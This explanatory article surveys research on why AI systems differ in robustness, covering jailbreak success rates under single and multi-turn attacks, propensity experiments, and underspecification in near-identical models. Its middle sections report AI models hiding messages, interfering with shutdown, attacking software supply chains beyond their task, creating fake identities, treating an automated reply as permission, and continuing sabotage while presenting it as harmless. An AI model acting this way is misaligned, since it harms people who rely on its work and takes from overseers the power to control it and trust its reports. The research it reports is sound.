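# Why some AI systems stay robust under stress while others fail

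## What is to be explained, and the terms needed

Robustness, in machine learning, is the ability of a system to keep its intended behaviour when inputs, data or circumstances become harder than those in its training and ordinary testing. AI systems vary widely in robustness, and ordinary tests reveal only some of the differences. Two image classifiers (programs that sort pictures into categories) may be equally accurate on photographs but differ in accuracy on drawings. Two chatbots may refuse every dangerous request in a safety test, yet one may comply when a user keeps trying. Researchers want to know what in the systems or their training causes these differences. With an answer, developers could build robustness into the next system, and evaluators could look for weaknesses before a release.

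### A question about two systems

Philosophers call "Why did this system hold when that similar one failed?" a contrastive question. To answer it, we need to find a difference between the two cases, not list every cause of either. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) applies the philosophical work on such questions to AI and includes an example from the philosopher Hesslow. Someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay and a barn burns down. Oxygen and dry hay also caused the fire, but barns that never burned have both, so only the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the others didn't. Similarly, many facts about a failed AI system can't explain why it failed when another held, because they are true of both. For example, the makers of both systems may have trained them on text from the internet.

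Hesslow set two conditions for a good answer. If the cigarette explains why this barn burned and the others did not, the others would also have burned with a cigarette in the hay, and this one would not have burned without it. Researchers can test these conditions on AI models by adding the supposed cause to the model that stayed robust to see whether it fails, or removing it from the model that failed to see whether it stays robust.

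The philosopher Temple argued that contrastive questions are not special, because "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?". Lipton, whose account Miller builds on, replied that answering the second question requires far more, namely a full explanation of P and another of the absence of Q. In practice, nobody can list every cause of a behaviour in a network with billions of adjustable numbers, as a full explanation would require, but finding one difference between two networks may be feasible.

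### Three kinds of stress

An adversarial input is one chosen to make the system fail. A user who rewords a refused request until the chatbot complies is supplying adversarial inputs.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, and it can occur without an attacker. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers on images altered in gradual steps towards the style of a painting or a cartoon. With the cartoon style, the gaps between models widened as the shift grew. The ranking of the models also changed with the kind and size of the shift, so it may not be possible to say which model is more robust without specifying both.

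Pressure is a situation that pushes a model towards misbehaviour without inputs designed to trick it. Suppose a coding assistant has failed the same tests ten times and its user wants them all to pass by evening. Rewriting the tests has become the easiest way to make them pass, even though nobody is trying to fool the assistant.

### What "similar" can mean

The more two systems have in common, the fewer differences could explain why one failed. Models from the same developer can still differ widely. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) ran an automated search for behaviours that turn up in the wrong context. For misplaced refusals, the figure was 100% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, but 1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. For misplaced code, however, Opus 4.5 had the highest figure of the three, at 32%, compared with 28% and 15% for the other two.

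Systems that share an architecture, the layout of the network, allow a tighter comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network. On each version, it tested several methods for flagging pictures unlike the training data. Which method worked depended heavily on the version. With the hardest test pictures left out, the particular pairing of version and method accounted for about a third of the variation in scores.

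Systems are matched even more closely when they share a training recipe, meaning the same layout, data and settings. Two runs of one recipe may differ only in the random numbers that set the starting values and shuffle the examples.

The last sense is a shared test score, which guarantees the least about what two systems have in common. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled each model's answers many times over 90 prompts, because a model that refuses once may not refuse the next time. Multiplying the failure rate per use by the number of uses in real deployment showed that one model could produce at least ten times as many failures as another with a comparable benchmark score.

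### What a clean test leaves open

A score measures behaviour, and different internal workings can produce the same behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task contained clues that let a model guess the right answer from only one of the two sentences. A model that compares the sentences and a model that uses the clue would score similarly on such data, but differently on sentence pairs without the clue.

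Statistics sets another limit, even for a perfect score. Suppose each use of a system fails independently with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$. Set that chance at 5%, solve for $p$, and the result is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. So 3,000 independent tests without a failure still allow, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. (The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The rule gives an upper limit.)

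Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight suites of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, can at best support an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, about one failure in 174. The largest suite, with 2,100 items, lowers that limit to 0.14%. Kaur still sees value in such tests, since 299 prompts without a failure are enough if the concern is a failure rate of 1%. But the tests are inadequate for rare failures, which matter most where a single failure would be catastrophic.

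Real tests also tend not to be independent. Their writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others from that template. With families of 25 prompts and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample to about 29% of its nominal size. The 3,000 tests then count as fewer than 900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.34%, although the correction is approximate.

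The larger assumption is that use resembles the test. In Kaur's extreme case, all failures lie among inputs that the test almost never samples but users supply almost all the time, so a system can score perfectly and still fail nearly always in use. Milder mismatches may be common. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because those queries came from ordinary users, the comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks. Test results may also be a poor guide to use if developers tuned the system to pass, a possibility considered in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024). A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and adjust its behaviour.

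An adversary breaks the condition outright, because an adversary does not draw inputs at random. If a system fails on one phrasing in a thousand, ordinary users will meet a failure about once in a thousand uses. An unskilled attacker who tries a thousand random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that causes a failure, and can then reuse it to make the system fail almost every time.

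Testers can also use skilled attackers. In Kaur's illustration, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, that failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But the whole campaign counts as a single trial, no matter how many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

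Differences in robustness may need little explanation beyond differences in capability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that robustness mostly comes with being good at the task. Within one benchmark, its measure of consistency had a similar distribution across models, which it takes as evidence that models have little robustness of their own. *CNS-Bench* likewise attributes part of the advantage of larger image models to their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. The first step in any comparison should therefore be to check whether the more robust system is simply the more capable one. However, consistency across test configurations is a mild test, and it is weak evidence of how a system will behave under attack or pressure.

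### What an explanation can offer

An explanation of a failure may describe the mechanism, which is the internal computation that caused the failure. It may also identify the training cause, which is whatever in the data or training procedure produced that mechanism, or forecast new failures. In the language-inference example, the mechanism would be a computation that responds to a clue in one sentence, the training cause would be a dataset that rewarded this computation, and the forecast would be errors wherever the clue is missing or misleading.

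One can have any of these without the others. The clue in the dataset shows that a model could have learned the shortcut, but not whether a given model did. A correct description of a mechanism may not explain how the mechanism arose. A forecast based only on correlation can still be accurate. Lee and colleagues want interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, to produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They concede that many current mechanistic claims do not meet this standard.

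### The tools

Most recent work concerns language models. Roughly, a language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total, called the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed in ordinary use. Activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular input.

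Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent, for instance by training it on example answers and rewarding it when its own answers are good. Two models can share the same pretraining but differ in post-training, so post-training is an obvious place to look for a cause of differences in robustness.

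A behavioural test covers only a system's inputs and outputs. Mechanistic evidence concerns the computation in between, although *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that people now use "mechanistic" for almost any work with a model's internals. The basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers treat the activations at one point in the network as coordinates in a space of thousands of dimensions, and usually model a feature as a direction in that space. The distance along that direction shows how strongly the property is present. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions (superposition), so the directions overlap and are hard to separate.

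*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods for doing so and grades how well each supports a causal claim.

- A **probe** is a simple classifier that learns to read a property off the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. Its causal support is weak, because information can be present in a network that never uses it.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller-scale network that looks for features without labels. It re-describes an activation $x$ as a much longer list $a$, typically 16 to 128 times as long, with few entries active at once, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from it. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\|a\|_1$. The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the $\lambda$ term penalises heavy use of the list.
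- **Ablation** removes or silences a component to see what changes. A related method, patching, replaces an activation with the one from another input. Zhang and colleagues rate the causal support of both as strong, with the warning that the intervention can create artefacts.
- **Steering** adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and watches the behaviour.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) demonstrates removal and steering with a group of features for the months of the year in Mistral-7B, a small open language model. On prompts where the model named a month 86.1% of the time, removing the group lowered that rate to 40.9%. On prompts where a month was unlikely (5.6%), adding the group raised the rate to 78.7%. Interventions on comparison groups and random directions barely changed either rate.

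It is easy to infer too much from this kind of control. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined a published feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that responds to names unfamiliar to the model. Strong steering with this feature makes the model decline nearly every question about such names. When Che and Li set the feature to values it takes on natural inputs, the behaviour hardly changed. The strong steering had apparently moved the network to a state it does not ordinarily reach.

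Their stricter tests come close to Hesslow's two conditions. They install the feature's natural value in a matched input that lacks the behaviour, and they remove it from an input that shows the behaviour. The two results can disagree: for a direction that separates known from unknown names, installation worked well and removal poorly in Llama 3.1 8B, while the reverse was true in Gemma. A set of 147 grammar features in a much smaller model did well on both tests, though how well depended on how the researchers inserted the values. Since features can pass these tests, a claim that a network uses a feature should include evidence that the feature passes them.

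Researchers have studied why some systems are more robust than others in several ways. They compare released models under the same stress, which is realistic but leaves many differences uncontrolled. They train near-identical models and test them on new data, so that the models differ by little except chance. They use theory and toy models, where they can work out the whole mechanism but must then argue that large systems share it. They change one ingredient of training and hold the rest fixed, which is the most direct way to identify a cause in training. They also intervene inside trained networks to find the mechanism. Case reports from real use have no controls, but they record failures that nobody had thought to test for.

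## Comparing released models under the same stress

The simplest way to study differences in robustness is to give many released models the same test. People already use these models, so the results matter to anyone choosing between them. Such tests show how large the differences are and can suggest which situations reveal them.

### Single prompts and persistent attackers

Most safety benchmarks send a model one prompt and grade one answer, but a real attacker can try again. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together received 6,986 multi-turn attacks. For each test, they reported the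 attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on (xAI) | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.05% | 7.89% |
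| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off (xAI) | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro (Amazon) | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok with reasoning off have almost the same rate on single prompts, but under multi-turn attack Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models and Grok with reasoning off has the highest. A buyer who looked only at single-prompt scores would miss this difference, the largest in the study. The five Claude models had rates between 2.19% and 3.64% on single prompts and between 11.16% and 16.20% under multi-turn attack. Across all 15 models, five rates rose by more than 15 percentage points, while those of the three Nova models fell by more than 15.

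The gap between the columns may reflect the subjects of the attacks as well as their persistence, because the two sets seem to cover different requests. Hate speech and profanity led the single-prompt failures, while murder was the worst multi-turn category.

Small differences within the multi-turn column also mean little. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks on average, so a rate near 12% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because a typical conversation contained almost five attacks, and attacks in the same conversation are not independent. Most of the eight models between 7.89% and 16.20% can't be ranked with confidence.

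The large differences are much harder to dismiss. Conley and Chang sorted the attacks into five broad strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation. In this test, an attack's success depended far more on the model than on the strategy. The average success rate across models varied by only about ten percentage points from one strategy to another, but within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 points apart.

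One pair of results, both from Grok 4.1 Fast, comes close to a controlled comparison. The model has a setting that makes it write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In the same test, its multi-turn rate was 88.30% with the setting off and 43.47% with it on. This is evidence that something about the setting affects robustness, but it comes from one model, and xAI may have trained the two modes differently. Experiments that vary reasoning time directly are a better test of whether the reasoning itself helps. Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative rather than causal.

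Cisco has a commercial interest in concluding that no model is safe under repeated attack. In its summary of the study, it recommends protections outside the model and names its own product, Cisco AI Defense. That doesn't make the measurements wrong. But the researchers deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and they tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may add. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models under this test, but not for estimating how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

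### Size and capability

Larger models were not consistently more robust, which suggests that robustness does not mostly come with capability. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the two smaller versions, Mini and Nano, did better than the full model, with multi-turn rates of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half the full model's rate. Among Anthropic's models, the small Haiku 4.5 (13.53%) fell between the larger Opus 4.5 (11.16%) and Opus 4.6 (16.20%).

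Capability may be a better guide to performance against fixed attacks than against attacks that adapt. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of robustness to fixed attacks, closely follow general capability. Robustness to adaptive attacks had a fairly low correlation with capability. A rising score on a fixed set of attacks may therefore reflect a more capable model and be weak evidence of how that model would fare against someone who keeps trying.

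Newer models can also be harder to attack because their developers worked on protecting them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The release also reports that AISI could still bypass every system it tested and that protection varied across companies. Capability and safeguards both improved over this period, so we can't tell from the trend how much each contributed.

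### Measuring what changes behaviour

An attack success rate measures how often a model fails. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured what makes failures more or less likely. The researchers, most of them at AISI, put 23 models from four developers into 11 simulated work situations, or "environments". Each gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting on its own against norms or human intentions. For example, an assistant that selects important messages for a chief executive could hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant, and a spam filter could mark a security alert about AI as spam.

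The researchers avoid the word "misaligned" because it implies that the model's values caused the behaviour, when confusion about the task could also be the cause. All 678 cases of unsanctioned behaviour by GPT-5 occurred in one environment, where the model compiles a security review and should flag an incorrect automated decision. The researchers warn that confusion could explain some of these cases.

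#### Why changes are more informative than rates

When a model interferes with its own shutdown in a researcher's scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researcher may have found, after many attempts, a setup that would push the model into almost any behaviour. The rate of interference is consistent with both explanations.

A researcher can test whether a model tends to preserve itself or is merely susceptible to an elaborate setup by removing the threat to the model and keeping everything else the same. If the model tends to preserve itself, it should interfere less without the threat. If it is merely susceptible to the setup, removing the threat should matter no more than removing any other detail.

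One model may interfere with shutdown less than another because it has a weaker tendency to preserve itself, or because it is more reluctant to interfere with any process that people have set up. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the model will act when a threat to it doesn't look like a shutdown.

#### The design

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning they affect whether the unsanctioned action would make sense as a way for the model to achieve some goal.

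- whether the instructions give the model a goal
- whether that goal conflicts with what the people around it want
- whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model
- whether a human will review its actions
- whether the unsanctioned action would work
- whether the model's reasoning is private

The other six are instructions against misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, instructions about how to reason, the amount of irrelevant material, the date, and the label for the section where the model writes its reasoning. The researchers concede that the division is a judgement call.

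For each run, they chose the setting of each factor at random and independently of the others. Language models then judged whether the specified behaviour had occurred. With 628,653 samples, the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor while the others varied. They used a logistic model:

$$P(\text{unsanctioned action})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+c_1(F_1)+\cdots+c_{12}(F_{12}))}}$$

Here $F_i$ is the setting of factor $i$, $c_i(F_i)$ is the effect of that setting, and $b$ is a baseline. When the researchers pooled their data, they gave each model-environment pair its own baseline.

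The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In this model, the odds equal $e^{b+c_1(F_1)+\cdots+c_{12}(F_{12})}$, so changing one factor multiplies them by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2:1 doubles the odds. It raises a probability of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to about 2% (2 to 99), a probability of 33% (about 1 to 2) to about 50% (1 to 1), and a probability of 96% to about 98%.

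This scale makes it easier to compare models that misbehave at very different rates. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first is a fivefold increase and the second is barely noticeable. However, the equation adds the effects together in the exponent. If a threat mattered only when there was also a conflict of goals, the equation would average over the cases with and without a conflict and miss that the threat's effect depends on it.

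#### Circular analysis

Unsanctioned behaviour was rare. The researchers typically saw none in the first versions of the environments, so they edited the environments until it appeared. This practice is common in research on AI misbehaviour, and it creates a statistical problem known as circular analysis.

A researcher might start with a scenario that threatens the model, see no misbehaviour, and edit the details until some appears. If the researcher then removes the threat and the misbehaviour declines, that doesn't show that the threat caused the misbehaviour. The researcher selected details that produced misbehaviour in combination with the threat, partly by luck, so almost any change to the scenario should lower the rate. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

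To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each edit on random combinations of factor settings and randomly chosen models. They kept edits that raised the average rate across combinations, so that no single setting had an advantage. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but researchers still adjusted the environments to bring out bad behaviour, so the effects may differ in ordinary use.

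#### The results

Four factors had the largest effects: a stated goal, a conflict of goals, instructions against misaligned behaviour, and instructions about independence. When goals or goal conflicts had a clear effect in a particular model and environment, they increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time, which is hard to explain as a quirk of one setup.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the model's fit to the data. Let $A$ be the improvement from the strategic factors alone, $B$ the improvement from the non-strategic factors alone, and $C$ the improvement from all 12. The strategic share is

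$$\frac{A+(C-B)}{2C}$$

The numerator adds what the strategic factors explain alone to what they contribute once the other factors are included. Dividing by $2C$ averages the two and expresses the result as a share of the total. That share was slightly over half, with most models between 30% and 70%. Six of the 23 models had too little data for an estimate. The researchers aren't sure whether half is high or low.

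Whether the unsanctioned action would work had little effect on what the models did. It should have mattered a lot if they were choosing actions for their consequences. But the models may have overlooked the cues about whether the action would work, because these were often subtle, while threats and conflicts sometimes took up several paragraphs.

Models differed widely, even within one generation from one developer. In one email-assistant environment, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 behaved in an unsanctioned way in 89% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 27% and Opus 4.5 in 6%. More irrelevant material increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's, while Google's models changed little and OpenAI's gave mixed results. This suggests that something in how each company builds its models affects this response, but the experiment can't identify what it is.

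The researchers also sorted the models into four groups by capability. The importance of strategic factors showed no clear trend as capability rose. More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict, though individual models varied widely. Part of this trend comes from the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When goals conflicted, these models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email. This counts as unsanctioned behaviour, but it may just be caution. The same models also often said that they were being tested, which makes their results harder to interpret.

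### When a newer model oversteps more often

Successive models from one developer probably have more in common than models from different companies. AISI compared three OpenAI models as agents, acting through software tools over many steps. It tested in a simulation whether they would go outside their task and attack software projects that others rely on by planting malicious code in them. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of runs and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

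AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to clarify that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

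A completed attack requires skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much more skilled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that on a simulated company network that AISI had hardened against intruders, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. If both models had been equally willing and had attempted an out-of-scope attack in 30% of runs, with Astra nearly always succeeding and Sol succeeding about one time in five, the completion rates would be close to those AISI observed. However, Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, for example by creating fake identities to deceive developers. This makes a difference in willingness more plausible, although such activity also takes skill.

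Other tests put the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour and Sol had 73. However, Astra had more flags for searching for login credentials. OpenAI also describes Astra as substantially more resistant to jailbreaks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

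OpenAI has an interest in favourable results, but its findings and AISI's could both be correct, since Astra may be more robust in most situations and less robust in the kind that AISI simulated. OpenAI cautions in a clarification to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's main reservation about its result is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and acted differently because of them. AISI still thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, partly because agents attacked real systems earlier in 2026.

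AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Anthropic models as research agents. None sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then gave them work histories in which an earlier agent had begun a sabotage attempt. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

The larger difference appeared when AISI compared the models' private reasoning with what they showed the user. In cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the attempt, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An evaluator who read only the final outputs would have missed this difference. AISI does not know what caused it. The percentages cover only the small share of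 runs in which a model continued the sabotage, but the gap is still large.

### Human-like vision and robustness

Image models allow broader comparisons, because researchers can download hundreds of them and run the same attack on each. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested a popular explanation of robustness, that models resist adversarial inputs better when they process images more like humans do. They used 144 models and 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from primate brains, some compare its behaviour with that of people, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. The researchers then attacked each model with pixel changes nearly invisible to humans.

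Models' average scores for human-likeness predicted little about their robustness. Under the weakest attack, the average score on the brain benchmarks explained about 9% of the variation, and the average score on the behaviour benchmarks about 6%. Under the strongest attack, neither relationship was statistically significant. Ordinary task performance explained 19% of the variation under the weakest attack but only about 2% under the strongest. As with the language models in Cisco's test, being good at the task offered little protection against a determined attacker.

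Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. More robust models tended to respond to texture more like the primate visual system does, and to classify objects by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Hoak and colleagues call these benchmarks strong predictors and suggest that developers could train for the properties the benchmarks measure.

There are reasons to be cautious about that suggestion. With 105 benchmarks and three attack strengths, the researchers calculated 315 correlations. Even if no benchmark were related to robustness, about 16 correlations would pass the usual significance test by chance. The sample also included models that had undergone adversarial training, which makes models more robust and may also change how they process texture and shape. If so, human-like processing and robustness would occur together without one causing the other. The most robust models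 had similar benchmark profiles, which is consistent with both this explanation and the one Hoak and colleagues prefer.

### Too many differences at once

Released models differ in size, architecture, training data, post-training and safeguards, and developers keep many of the details private. With 15 or 23 models, there are more possible explanations than models to test them on. Cisco, for instance, observes that failure rates under multi-turn attack tended to rise more for models from companies that publicly emphasise capability than for models from companies that emphasise safety. A company's priorities may affect its models, but the closed models came from only five companies, so any other trait that divides those companies in the same way would fit the results equally well.

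Adding more models from the same companies would help less than it seems. The five Claude models in Cisco's test probably share many training methods, so their similar scores may be closer to one observation than to five.

Meeting Hesslow's conditions requires adding the supposed cause to the robust model or removing it from the one that failed. Outsiders can change a setting, such as Grok's reasoning mode, or the situation a model faces, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but they can't change a closed model's training. Such experiments can show that a conflict of goals makes a particular model more likely to misbehave. To find out why the same conflict affects another model less, researchers need models whose training they control.

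## Training near-identical models and testing them on new data

Researchers can train several models with the same recipe and change only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. The finished models often score nearly the same on ordinary tests. If they then behave differently on new data, the recipe can't explain the difference.

### Several rules that fit the same data

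McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test pairs, every copy's accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

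The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all of the second's words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words, but neither implies the other. On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the worst copies were consistently applying a wrong rule, and even the best copy was unreliable.

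A later analysis of the same 100 copies suggests that they had settled on different solutions. Training is like walking downhill through a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the model's error. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the copies that used word order in a different valley from those that used the shortcut. Both valleys were about equally low on the training task, so a copy could end up in either one by chance.

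D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argued that this problem is widespread. Training usually looks for a predictor $f$ with a low expected error on the training distribution $P$:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how wrong the prediction $f(X)$ is when the correct answer is $Y$. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similarly low values of $R_P$. Those predictors may disagree on data from another distribution, even though they score about the same on an ordinary test.

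Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data favour the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, so a model that ignored the ink would have been less accurate on the training data. Retraining with a new seed should produce the same flaw, whereas it may remove a flaw caused by underspecification.

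Researchers can separate the two problems by retraining a model with several random seeds and checking whether the copies fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found that copies with similar scores on ordinary tests performed differently on harder ones in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. The remedies also differ, because removing the reliance on ink lowers accuracy on the original test, while choosing from several equally accurate models the one that does best on harder tests doesn't have to.

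### Counting brackets or nesting them

In the BERT experiment, researchers could only infer which rules the copies had learned. For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a task whose candidate rules they knew in advance. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label strings of brackets True or False.

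Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule labels the string True if the totals match, $o(n)=c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires $o(j)\ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could label them all correctly with either rule. The new strings all satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule.

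The models' answers to the new strings revealed a third rule, a shortcut that labels a string True if it starts with an opening bracket. The four strings below show how the rules differ.

| String | Type | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | familiar | True | True | True |
| `((()` | familiar | False | False | True |
| `())(` | new | True | False | True |
| `)(` | new | True | False | False |

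The string `())(` has two opening and two closing brackets, so counting gives True. The shortcut also gives True because the string starts with an opening bracket. Nesting gives False because the first three symbols contain one opening bracket and two closing brackets. The string `)(` also has matching totals, but it starts with a closing bracket that has nothing to close, so only counting gives True.

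All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Li and colleagues scored the new strings by the nesting rule, so a model that always counts gets 0% and a model that always checks nesting gets 100%. The shortcut gets about 55%, the share of new strings that start with a closing bracket. Scoring by nesting is a convention, since nothing in the training data shows that counting is wrong. Whether a model that counts has failed depends on what its developer intended.

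Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, 18 followed the shortcut, and 28 scored at least 90%. Li and colleagues conclude that models follow one rule or another rather than a mixture. That description fits the one-layer models well but the deeper models less well. Of the 180 models with two or three layers, about 130 scored between 10% and 90%, which means many followed neither main rule consistently.

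#### Settings and chance

The researchers trained 15 models for each of 18 combinations of settings. They varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. For each combination, they paired five sets of starting weights with three orderings of the training examples.

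The number of heads had no clear effect, while depth had a large one. One-layer models never learned nesting, and two-layer models leaned towards nesting more than three-layer models did. Weight decay made the models' behaviour more uniform, favouring counting in models with one or three layers and nesting in models with two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight decay selects the simplest rule, unless the simplest rule changes with the size of the network.

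Chance also mattered. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training examples could change accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points in the most extreme cases. Two models trained with the same settings can therefore have nearly the same test score, even though one accepts `)(` and the other rejects it.

The number of layers and the weight decay still limited the effect of the random seed. No one-layer model learned nesting, whatever its seed, and every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay did. For developers, some settings may therefore make robustness less dependent on luck, even when they don't change the ordinary test score.

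### Leftover circuits

On familiar data, the shortcut would label all the True strings correctly but only half of the False ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. Yet the 18 models that used it on new strings scored at least 99% on familiar ones, so they must have used a different method on those.

Li and colleagues suggest that these models contain a vestigial circuit, a group of components that provided a useful shortcut early in training and remained after the model learned something better. Other components override this shortcut on familiar strings but not on new ones, where it determines the answer.

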